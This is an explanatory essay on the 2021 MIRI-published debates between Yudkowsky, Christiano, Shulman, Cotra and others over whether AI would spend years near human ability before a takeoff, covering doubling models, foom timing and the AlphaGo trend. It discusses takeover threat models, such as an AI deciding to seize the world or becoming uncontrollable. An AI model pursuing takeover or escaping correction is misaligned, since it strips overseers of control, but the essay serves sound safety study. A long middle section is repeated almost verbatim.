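# The 2021 debates over whether AI would pass through a long human-level period

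## The 2021 conversations and the question at stake

Between September and November 2021, a small group of researchers argued in writing about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of such systems, set up chat channels for the discussion and later published the logs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expected disaster by default. Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and several others were more hopeful, for different reasons. Much of the argument was about how long AI would stay near human ability before going far beyond it.

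The length of the human-level period matters because of the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend and continues to accept their correction. In 2021, nobody knew how to do this for a system much smarter than its makers. If AI spends years at roughly human ability, researchers can see how such systems go wrong while the mistakes are still recoverable, and can also use the systems to work on alignment. If AI crosses the human range in weeks, researchers can do neither, so someone must have a solution ready beforehand, and it must work the first time.

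The participants called AI's passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff". Christiano defended the slow or continuous view, in which a somewhat weaker AI with large effects of its own appears years before each very powerful one. Yudkowsky held the fast view, that AI may go from modest effects to overwhelming power in hours to months.

Ngo came near the question within minutes of the start of his first logged conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September. He agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult, but was more optimistic because "at a certain point AIs will be doing most of the work". He thought there was probably a lot of room between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over the world, and that AIs in that gap could help with alignment. Later that day Yudkowsky guessed that the "weirdly ~human AGI" phase would last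 less than five years before somebody could turn the same system up until it destroyed the world.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's log of 14 September, Soares, the moderator, stated the question directly. He suggested that their disagreement depended partly on "should we expect a longish regime of pre-scary cognition" that people could study and learn to align before the scary kind came. Two hours later he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed confident that humanity would not slowly traverse some "half-capable" window between systems that memorise shallow patterns and dangerous planners, and that much of Ngo's hope seemed to lie in that window. Soares noted that the part about Ngo was a more tentative extrapolation, though it fits what Ngo had written on 5 September.

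Yudkowsky's stated confidence varied a little. Asked whether humanity would spend much time with systems able to raise world output dramatically, he said he was not confident about this. When he reread the log in November, he thought he had understated his view, and said five years with such systems actually in use would be a very pleasant surprise. He thought no single principle ruled this out, but several undramatic things would have to go differently than he expected.

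### The participants and the logs

Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, and Soares was its executive director. Christiano had left OpenAI earlier in 2021 to start the Alignment Research Center. Ngo worked on AI governance and forecasting and had written a report on AGI safety from first principles. Filan (2022) interviewed him about it the following March in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Shah was a researcher at DeepMind and wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where she had produced a long forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Carl Shulman was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others mostly commented: Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk; Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR; and Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

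The participants typed on Discord in sessions of a few hours, with summaries and comments in Google Docs between sessions. The dated conversations run from 5 September to 27 November 2021. Bensinger edited and posted them, according to his *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting. MIRI edited the logs lightly, correcting typos and a few confusing sentences, moving some messages for flow, and withholding a few names. The logs appeared from November 2021 to the end of February 2022, and an open question-and-answer discussion followed in March.

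This makes them unusually frank but hard to use as a record. People think aloud, retract things and add comments weeks later. One reader, in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, found that the participants "tended to speak past each other" and had trouble finding predictions on which they differed. Another, in notes on a personal wiki (Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*), identified the same "pre-scary" period as a main crux and complained that Ngo seldom stated his own opinion. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any one argument his "main" one, since what he said depended on where the other person had got stuck.

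MIRI also hosted and edited the conversations and was one of the parties, so its summaries need some care. For example, according to MIRI's index of the series, Christiano held that GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology and needed only steady scaling. But in the log, when Yudkowsky spoke of "AGI tech", Christiano asked what that was.

Most of the text concerns the speed of takeoff and hardly mentions alignment research. The central conversation took place on 14–15 September, when Yudkowsky answered Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage, and the two then argued about how fast AI will be improving when it contributes as much to research as people do. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion on 20 and 21 September, asking what each view predicted and how much progress came from bigger computers or from new designs. In a follow-up, Shulman and Yudkowsky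 discussed animal brains as evidence about scaling. The last exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, from 19 October to 27 November, covered the new game-playing system EfficientZero, near-term forecasts and the evolution of human intelligence.

The link to alignment comes mainly from Ngo and Shah. In their September sessions, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what a less dangerous AI could usefully do. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written up on 25 September, Ngo started from the observation that AIs far less general than people had expected had solved several "grand challenges". He expected narrow systems to surpass people in many kinds of scientific research. In November, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a different worry, that an AI's capabilities may carry over to new situations more readily than its alignment does (*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, 2022). If so, a long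 human-level period would help less than it seems to, because what people learned from the weaker systems might fail on the stronger ones.

Ngo himself linked the two halves of the conversations at the end of the 14 September session, when he wrote that the disagreement had depended, "to a surprising extent", on takeoff speeds and asked for a longer reply to Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky began one that afternoon.

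### What the participants took as read

The dispute began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. Hanson expected gradual change, which Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone against Hanson, but he also conceded that he had argued about self-improvement and failed to foresee how far AI would get simply by running on far more hardware.

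In a February 2018 essay, Christiano made the gradual view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that AI would be very powerful before it was incredibly powerful, and that very powerful AI would already have a visible effect on the economy.

Christiano put world growth in 2021 at 3 to 4 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year, far above anything in the history of the world economy. If growth ran at 10, 15, 20 and 35 percent in successive years, output would slightly more than double, and if a year of 100 percent growth came afterwards, this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. If growth instead stayed at 5 percent until some AI doubled output within months, output would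 have grown only about 22 percent in the four years before, and the takeoff would be fast.

"Slow" is therefore a relative word. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces 1 unit, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so total output nearly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this world counts as a slow takeoff. Yet its yearly growth rates, leaving human growth aside, are roughly 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent. Three years before the one-year doubling began, someone living there would have seen little out of the ordinary.

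The same model fails the test if AI output grows faster than roughly threefold a year. If it grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and AI would have added only about 12 percent to output on top of normal growth over the preceding four years.

The test might also never be settled. Yudkowsky mainly expected ordinary growth until everyone died. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system as the first one-year doubling, in which case the slow view would fail the test. In a 21 September comment on the Ngo log, Shah thought the criterion was an odd thing to watch for in a really fast takeoff, since people would presumably die before any such doubling.

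Christiano's test is an imperfect proxy for the question of alignment, because it measures economic output, which depends on law, investment and habit as well as on what AI can do. A laboratory might have human-level AI for three years, and learn a great deal from it, while regulation kept the effect on world output small. That world could fail the test and still give alignment researchers most of what they wanted. Or robots and narrow software might double the economy without helping those researchers at all. Ngo saw this difficulty during the conversation of 14 September. When Yudkowsky kept replying about GDP, Ngo objected that he had asked about impressive acts precisely to separate what AI could do from whether anyone was allowed to use it. A later report from Open Philanthropy measured takeoff by capability instead, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive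 tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

### AI in September 2021

The participants had little evidence to go on. ChatGPT would not come out for more than a year. The best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, which continued whatever text a user gave it. Ngo thought it could do "a bunch of reasoning tasks" but had little in the way of goals, and he noted that it became incoherent over longer stretches. Yudkowsky thought it contained an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns. OpenAI was selling access to it, with no visible effect on the economy.

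OpenAI had only just released Codex, its model for writing computer code. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable, given that the next-best coding assistant was not useful. Christiano agreed that the earlier assistants were not useful and called Codex "unquestionably a radically better tech demo", but said it was not useful either. Codex's showpiece was a simple asteroid game, so neither seems to have been far wrong.

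DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, was the strongest scientific result. Yudkowsky thought it was good enough to begin replacing other ways of finding protein structures, though without a visible effect on GDP. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for and guessed its value was small. The other standard examples were DeepMind's game-playing systems. AlphaGo and AlphaZero had beaten the best human and machine opponents at board games, and MuZero learned Atari games as well. Christiano roughly estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and perhaps ten times that on hardware research.

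An aside by Yudkowsky on 5 September illustrates the level of the discussion. He was inclined to say that nobody should be surprised if GPT-4, which did not yet exist, could multiply 27 by 18 but could not find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He then partly withdrew this, because evidence from Codex suggested that the two skills were more closely related.

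## The case for a passage lasting years

Christiano expected AI to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks", including AI research. On 14 September, Yudkowsky asked for his ten-year predictions. According to the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become more useful in each field until its output roughly equaled that of people, which is the crossover point. To estimate the time from there to takeoff, he asked how long AI systems would take to double their impact, and guessed about a year rather than weeks.

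The one-year figure comes from the pace of progress before the crossover, when AI's output equals people's. Until then, people do most of the work of improving AI, so it improves about as fast as people can improve it. Christiano saw no reason for this pace to change suddenly at the crossover, unless research spending were rising much faster by then. Total output does grow faster around that point, because AI's share is growing faster than people's and has become large enough to make a noticeable difference.

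He applied the same reasoning to AI research. At some point AI makes the whole field, people and machines together, twice as productive at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, and not when doubling still took a year. He thought cultural evolution must have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

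Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory that had been. He doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, asking, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly results improve on a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

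Yudkowsky also asked whether it would count if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks it really had. If human gatekeepers held that output back permanently, he would have been wrong. He also said he would expect a fast takeoff if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day became willing. So on his model, a long ban on automated AI research could be dangerous if it ended abruptly.

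### The doublings after the crossover

Cotra joined Christiano and Yudkowsky's discussion a week later. In the log of 21 September, Christiano put numbers on the simplest version of his model, in which AI and people are perfect substitutes in research. He expected AI output to double every year for several years. AI would then take over, and the next doublings would take six months, three months and so on.

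In the accelerating part, the first doubling of AI output takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and so on, which totals twelve months even if the doublings continue forever. After three doublings, ten and a half months have passed and output is eight times what it was at the crossover. Ten doublings would multiply output by about a thousand and take all but nine hours of the year, though physical limits would presumably interfere before then.

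Christiano gave the series only as a rough illustration, but a simple model gives the same total. Suppose that people working alone would double AI's research output every year, and that AI adds to this pace in proportion to its own output. Let *a* be AI's contribution divided by people's. Then *a* grows at a rate proportional to *a*(1 + *a*). It takes about three years and one month to rise from 1/16 to 1, the crossover, and exactly one more year to reach infinity.

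Most of the useful time comes before the crossover, the point at which AI does as much research as people. Alignment researchers who waited until then would have about six months before AI did twice as much research as people, and three more before it did four times as much. But for about three years before the crossover, AI would already contribute substantially while still contributing less than they did. Output here combines quantity with quality, however, so many mediocre systems could equal the output of the human field without any one of them being much like a skilled colleague.

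Christiano considered this version "kind of unlikely but at least coherent", and near the fast end of what he found plausible. He thought people and AI together would most likely make faster progress than AI alone, because their strengths complement each other. Research would then speed up before AI could do it unaided. In "Takeoff Speeds", he had argued that people would still be "modestly improving output" when they dropped out of a process, so removing them would not suddenly speed it up. Yudkowsky replied that this was a poor description of how horses got removed from automobiles, or people from playing Go.

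The last stretch could be shorter if human investment in self-improving AI grew very steeply near the end. If it grew from a few individuals' efforts to Google spending $10 billion within a few years, for example, the doublings before the crossover would take less than a year.

### How long an AI would need to foom

In the same conversation, Cotra recalled Yudkowsky saying that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours in the middle of a foom, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She pointed out that Christiano basically believed it would take a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could foom in two years would exist before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier.

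Christiano imagined plotting how long an AI would take to foom by itself against the date. He expected a smooth curve and guessed that the time would halve each year, given the current progress in hardware and software. Going from two years (17,520 hours) to two hours takes about 13 halvings. If people alone kept driving progress at that rate, an AI that could foom in two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needed two years.

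In practice nobody would get that far along the curve. Suppose someone starts the two-year AI as soon as it exists. A system built a year later needs one year, so it finishes at the same time, while one built after two years needs six months and finishes half a year later. Waiting until the time required has fallen to about 17 months gives the earliest finish, but saves only a month. Any AI able to foom in an afternoon would therefore arrive after a slower foom had already happened. Christiano had made this point on 14 September, saying that if the "world ending prototype" could foom in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom".

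Before the crossover, an AI that needed 16 years would be pointless to run, since within three years people would have a version that needed only two. Christiano thought nobody was building such an AI in 2021 because it would be "uselessly slow even if successful".

The rate of halving was a guess based on little data. Christiano cited an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard had halved about every year or slightly longer. He expected the power needed for a foom to fall more slowly, but better hardware would add to the gain.

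A more serious difficulty is that the curve may not exist for weak systems. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would foom even if it had a billion times longer to think than the systems of thirty years later. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just keep producing web pages. But he thought the question made no sense below some minimum level, which was probably not hard to reach. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about what happens at that level, where the time to foom drops from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected that number to be small, while Christiano expected it to be large and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. If Yudkowsky was right about it, no slow foom would come before the fast one, and the arithmetic of halvings would give no protection.

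### Innovation and industry

Both calculations assume that AI improves gradually right up to the crossover. Christiano accepted that if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, "then it would happen extremely fast", but most of his other arguments are reasons to think it would not be like AlphaZero.

One argument for a passage lasting years is that people build AI to be useful. Christiano argued in 2018 that the gap between chimpanzees and humans need not mean AI will improve in sudden jumps, because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build things, and traits nobody is optimizing can change very quickly. If general ability is valuable, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it early, so it will first appear in a weak form. Yudkowsky thought the last part "very plausibly true", but he doubted that the weak form would stay weak for years once somebody put a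 hundred times more computing power into it. He also complained that Christiano had offered no curve of his own relating investment to ability, only reasons why evolution's curve might not apply.

Christiano also argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much for an AI that would only transform it. Yudkowsky objected that this takes alignment for granted, because it assumes that everyone can safely use the most powerful system they can build.

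On 21 September Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano differed over whether AGI was more like an innovation or a performance measure for a whole large industry. Christiano agreed, and said that innovations usually have little impact at first and become more like industries as people improve them and scale them up. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, he said, which was also why so few people had been working on it. Deep learning, by contrast, looked to him like "an absolutely stereotypical industry" that was scaling up in an increasingly predictable way. In the follow-up log of 22–24 September by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra explained the difference using the first flight at Kitty Hawk. In her account, Yudkowsky thought the flight corresponded to AGI, which was still to come, while Christiano thought it corresponded to something like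 AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, so that AI was already in the equivalent of aviation's later history.

Christiano asked for an example other than nuclear weapons of a technology with the sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind. The atomic bomb seemed to him the limit of how sudden such an impact could be, and even it took years to develop and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky answered that he expected AGI to be a disaster largely because he expected it to be different from earlier technologies. If it were just like nuclear weapons or coal, he would not be much more worried about it than about them.

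Bensinger raised what seems to me the best objection to this use of history.

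## The case for a passage lasting years

Christiano expected AI to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks", including AI research. In a logged discussion on 14 September, Yudkowsky asked for his ten-year predictions. Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become more useful in each field until it reached a crossover point, where its output roughly equaled that of people. To estimate the time from crossover to takeoff, he considered how long AI systems take to double their impact. He guessed that this doubling takes about a year rather than weeks.

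The one-year figure comes from the pace of progress before the crossover. Until then people do most of the work of improving AI, so AI improves about as fast as people can improve it. Christiano saw no reason for this pace to change suddenly when AI's output matched people's, unless research spending was rising much faster by then. Total output does speed up around the crossover, because AI's part is growing faster than people's and has become large enough to noticeably affect the total.

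He applied the same reasoning to AI research. At some point, AI would make the whole field, people and machines together, twice as productive at improving AI. Doubling the field's speed again might take another six months, and the next doubling might take three. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, and not when doubling still took a year. He thought cultural evolution must have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

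Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory that had been. He doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress: "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly results improve on a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

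Yudkowsky also asked whether it would count if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, including whatever bottlenecks it really had. If human gatekeepers held that output back permanently, he would have been wrong. He also said he would expect a fast takeoff if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day became willing. So on his model, a long ban on automated AI research could be dangerous if it ended abruptly.

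### The doublings after the crossover

In the log of his 21 September discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated doubling times for the simplest version of his model, in which AI and people are perfect substitutes in research. He expected AI output to double every year for several years. AI would then take over, and the next doublings would take six months, three months and so on.

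In the accelerating part, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take only twelve months in total. After three doublings, or ten and a half months, AI output is eight times what it was at the crossover. Ten doublings would multiply output by about a thousand and take all but nine hours of the year, though physical limits would presumably interfere before then.

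Christiano gave the series only as a rough illustration, but a small model gives the same total. Suppose that people working alone would double AI's research output every year, and that AI adds to this pace in proportion to its own output. Let *a* be AI's contribution divided by people's. Then *a* grows at a rate proportional to *a*(1 + *a*). It takes about three years and one month to rise from 1/16 to 1, the crossover, and exactly one more year to reach unlimited growth.

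Most of the useful time therefore comes before the crossover. Alignment researchers who waited until AI did as much research as people would have about six months before it did twice as much, and another three months before it did four times as much. In the three years or so before the crossover, they would have had AI that contributed substantially but still less than they did. "Output" here combines quantity with quality, so many mediocre systems could together equal the output of the human field without any one of them being much like a skilled colleague.

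Christiano considered this version "kind of unlikely but at least coherent", and near the fast end of what he found plausible. He thought people and AI together would most likely make faster progress than AI alone, because their strengths complement each other. He therefore expected research to speed up before AI could do it unaided. In "Takeoff Speeds", he had argued that people would still be "modestly improving output" when they dropped out of a process, so their departure would not cause a sudden speedup. Yudkowsky replied that this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses, or how programs overtook people at Go.

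The last stretch could be shorter if human investment in self-improving AI grew very steeply near the end. If it went from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years, for example, the doublings before the crossover would take less than a year.

### How long an AI would need to foom

In the same conversation, Cotra recalled that Yudkowsky had given a wide range for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI, from two hours in the middle of a foom to a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She pointed out that a couple of years was basically what Christiano believed. Christiano ruled out the two hours, because an AI that could foom in two years would exist before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but they disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years earlier.

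Christiano imagined plotting how long an AI would take to foom by itself against the date. He expected a smooth curve and guessed that the time would halve each year, given the current progress in hardware and software. Two years is 17,520 hours, so reaching two hours takes about 13 halvings. If people alone kept driving progress at that rate, the two-hour AI would arrive about 13 years after the two-year one.

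In practice nobody would get that far along the curve. If someone starts the two-year AI as soon as it exists, it finishes after two years. A system built a year later needs one year and finishes at the same time, while one built after two years needs six months and finishes half a year after the first. Starting when the time required has fallen to about 17 months gives the earliest finish, but saves only a month. Any AI able to foom in an afternoon would therefore arrive after a slower foom had already happened. Christiano had made this point on 14 September, saying that if the final system could foom in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom".

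Before the crossover, by contrast, an AI that needed 16 years would be pointless to run, because people would have a two-year version within three years. Christiano thought nobody was building such an AI in 2021 because it would be "uselessly slow even if successful".

The rate of halving was a guess based on little data. Christiano cited an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard had halved in a bit over a year. He expected the power needed for a foom to fall more slowly, but better hardware would add to the gain.

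A more serious difficulty is that the curve may not exist for weak systems. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would foom even if it had a billion times longer to think than the systems of thirty years later. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, which would just keep producing web pages, but he thought the minimum level at which the question made sense was probably not hard to reach. Cotra suggested that the two men disagreed about what happens at that level, where the time to foom drops from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected that number to be small, while Christiano expected it to be large and then to keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. If Yudkowsky was right, no slow foom would come before the fast one, and the argument from halvings would not apply.

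### Innovation and industry

Both calculations assume that AI improves gradually up to the crossover. Christiano accepted that if AI's work on improving AI went the way AlphaZero had, "then it would happen extremely fast", but most of his other arguments are reasons to think it would not go that way.

One argument for a passage lasting years is that people build AI to be useful. Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, and that traits can change very quickly when nothing is optimizing them, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans need not mean that AI will jump suddenly too. If general ability is valuable, designers will accept expensive, slow systems to get it early, so it will first appear in a weak form. Yudkowsky thought this last part "very plausibly true", but doubted that the weak form would stay weak for years once somebody put a hundred times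 more computing power into it. He also complained that Christiano had offered no curve of his own relating investment to ability, only reasons why evolution's curve might not apply.

Christiano also argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it, and to collect the profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky objected that this takes alignment for granted, because it assumes everyone can safely use the most powerful system they can build.

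On 21 September Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano differed over whether AGI was more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for a whole large industry. Christiano agreed. He said that innovations usually have little impact at first and become more like industries as people scale them up. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, which was also why so few people had been working on it. Deep learning, by contrast, looked to him like "an absolutely stereotypical industry" that was growing in an increasingly predictable way. In the follow-up log of 22–24 September with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra illustrated the difference with the first flight at Kitty Hawk. Yudkowsky's equivalent of that flight was AGI, which was still to come, while Christiano's was something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep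 learning boom. In Christiano's view, AI was therefore already in a period comparable to the later history of aviation.

Christiano asked for any example besides nuclear weapons of a technology with the sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind. Even the atomic bomb, which seemed to him an extreme case, took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky answered that he expected AGI to be a disaster largely because he expected it to be different from earlier technologies. He said he would not be much more worried about AGI than about nuclear weapons or coal if it were just like them.

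Bensinger doubted that the history of technology had much bearing on the question. He argued that how fast ships grew or bridges lengthened has nothing to do with whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do human-level science on modest computers. Shulman replied that the historical record is evidence of how often big discoveries occur. With thousands or millions of people contributing, advances had mostly averaged out into steady progress, in computer science as in other fields. This makes a giant leap unlikely, though not impossible.

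Christiano's most testable claim was that jumps shrink as a field grows, because well-funded groups have already taken the easy gains. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power. He thought a single innovation would probably save less than a factor of ten in machine translation, and he expected less than a factor of two for the tasks that would transform the world. At one doubling a year, a saving of less than a factor of two would skip less than a year of progress.

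Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the 2017 network design on which GPT-3 runs, would have broken the fourfold limit. Christiano thought it probably would not have, but then he looked at the original paper, where the saving was about a hundredfold for English-to-German translation and tenfold for English-to-French. He said this surprised him, and he counted both the transformer and AlphaFold as evidence against his view. He still kept his prediction, because he thought the transformer had been a much smaller jump than AlexNet and that later jumps would be smaller still, though two jumps are weak evidence of a trend.

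### The dispute over AlphaGo

Yudkowsky repeatedly brought up Go. AlphaGo had beaten the professional Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, often called AlphaZero in the logs, was much stronger still. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated how far Go progress had broken from its earlier trend, and on the morning of 21 September he tried to work out how large the break was.

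Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the handicap a strong player gives a weaker one. Christiano found that programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached a good amateur level by 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui came four years later and was four or five stones stronger, with one stone due to more computing power during play. This was close to the trend, and the best humans were only a stone or two stronger. But AlphaGo Zero then added about eight more stones. After allowing for computing power and for an evaluation method that made the program look stronger, Christiano granted that DeepMind had been about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

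Two and a half hours later he corrected himself, using Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind put its best system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the system 11 years ahead of the trend. At least two of those years came from hardware, and games between versions of the same program exaggerate rating differences at the top, so he lowered the figure to between seven and nine. In a later edit he settled on ten, "a lot bigger than 5".

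The difference matters if anything similar could happen on the way to a foom. A five-year jump along Christiano's curve would cut the time an AI needs from two years to about three weeks, and a ten-year jump would cut it to 17 hours.

His explanation was that there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go", and a single programmer could hold the record until a large laboratory took an interest. By the time AI could automate AI research, he expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars, so no newcomer could outspend everyone before it in the same way. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

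Yudkowsky said that Elo was the obvious measure, and he suspected hindsight in the use of stones. Somebody might have looked through the past until they found a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. His reply answers the complaint about the measure but gives less support to the explanation based on spending. Christiano said that to predict AlphaGo Zero, one would need to know how progress depended on research money as the work passed from one programmer to a large team, and nobody had worked that out beforehand.

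Yudkowsky did not remember anyone in the field predicting a year in advance that AlphaGo would beat professional players. Skilled forecasters had given it a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed at the time. Shulman had bet on AlphaGo, and he told Yudkowsky in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that the earlier trend in Go was a big part of his reasoning, along with DeepMind's rise in spending. This is good evidence that the trend was useful before the Lee Sedol match, but Shulman was also extrapolating from the version that beat Fan Hui, and that earlier win had surprised Yudkowsky most.

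Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what counts as relevant investment. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies had been spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, but none of it had gone to another well-equipped team of fifteen building a similar system. He argued that AGI might likewise come from a strange prototype at the edge of a rich industry. Christiano said at one point that the whole argument seemed to depend on whether using AI to improve AI was an odd application that people might overlook. He thought people would be working on it seriously.

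### Shulman's argument from feedback

Shulman agreed with Christiano about Go and the rarity of jumps, but he expected AI to spend much less time at the human level. He thought broadly human-level AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year.

His reason was a feedback loop. People design the chips and write the software that AI depends on. As AI takes over more of that work, it speeds up its own improvement, which lets it take over still more. He set out the loop again in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, where he noted that computer time was not the main cost for the companies that design and make chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, later considered a version of the loop in which AI finds better software for existing hardware. That version avoids a common objection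 from skeptics, that new chips take too long to build.

Shulman thought feedback alone was enough to produce wild acceleration at the end. Yudkowsky's kind of fast takeoff also required a huge algorithmic leap, without cruder predecessors, just as the feedback was getting under way. Shulman called this a "separate, additional miracle" and thought that needing it made the scenario much less likely. He allowed that AI was somewhat more likely to reach any given milestone during an unusually productive stretch, such as the one that began with AlexNet. But AI had been passing human competence in one field after another for decades, and was learning a great deal of mathematics and language with networks far smaller than a human brain. He took both facts as evidence that AI's rise would be smoother than that of modern humans.

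On this view, the years of useful AI would come before general parity with humans. Shulman expected a lot of economic value to "leak out" from systems with worse general intelligence than people but with advantages such as vastly more experience. The weaknesses that kept such systems from fully automating AI research would also hamper them elsewhere, to varying degrees, and would fade gradually. He looked for parts of the American economy where regulation would not stop them. Software development was worth nearly half a trillion dollars a year, and its internal work was almost entirely unregulated. Manufacturing and warehouses were also fairly open, and in medicine or law a licensed professional could relay a machine's advice.

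Yudkowsky found the list too optimistic. He said the same style of reasoning in early 2020 would have led him to expect some country to build vaccine factories and sell doses long before American regulators approved them. Shulman answered that the historical figures for growth and AI progress already include a normal amount of folly, and that AI would be a very powerful technology even after "a historically typical haircut".

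Shulman said he would be convinced that Yudkowsky was right by sudden large kinks in AI's progress on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics competition. The kinks would have to come from a single local discovery much bigger than the transformer, not from more computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he declined to predict any for the next three years.

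## The case for a passage too short to use

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly weaker AI would come before any very powerful one, but doubted it would matter much. In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano had written that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as much. On 14 September Yudkowsky called this "a massively invalid reasoning step". He argued that a precursor can contain 95 percent of the technology and have less than 10 percent of the impact. If AI is like that, people may not have an AI worth using until shortly before they have one they cannot control.

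### What a precursor can do

Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80 percent slower. An almost critical nuclear pile did precede the first critical one, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, but only by an hour. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions had appeared a year before it. He also could not think of a company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

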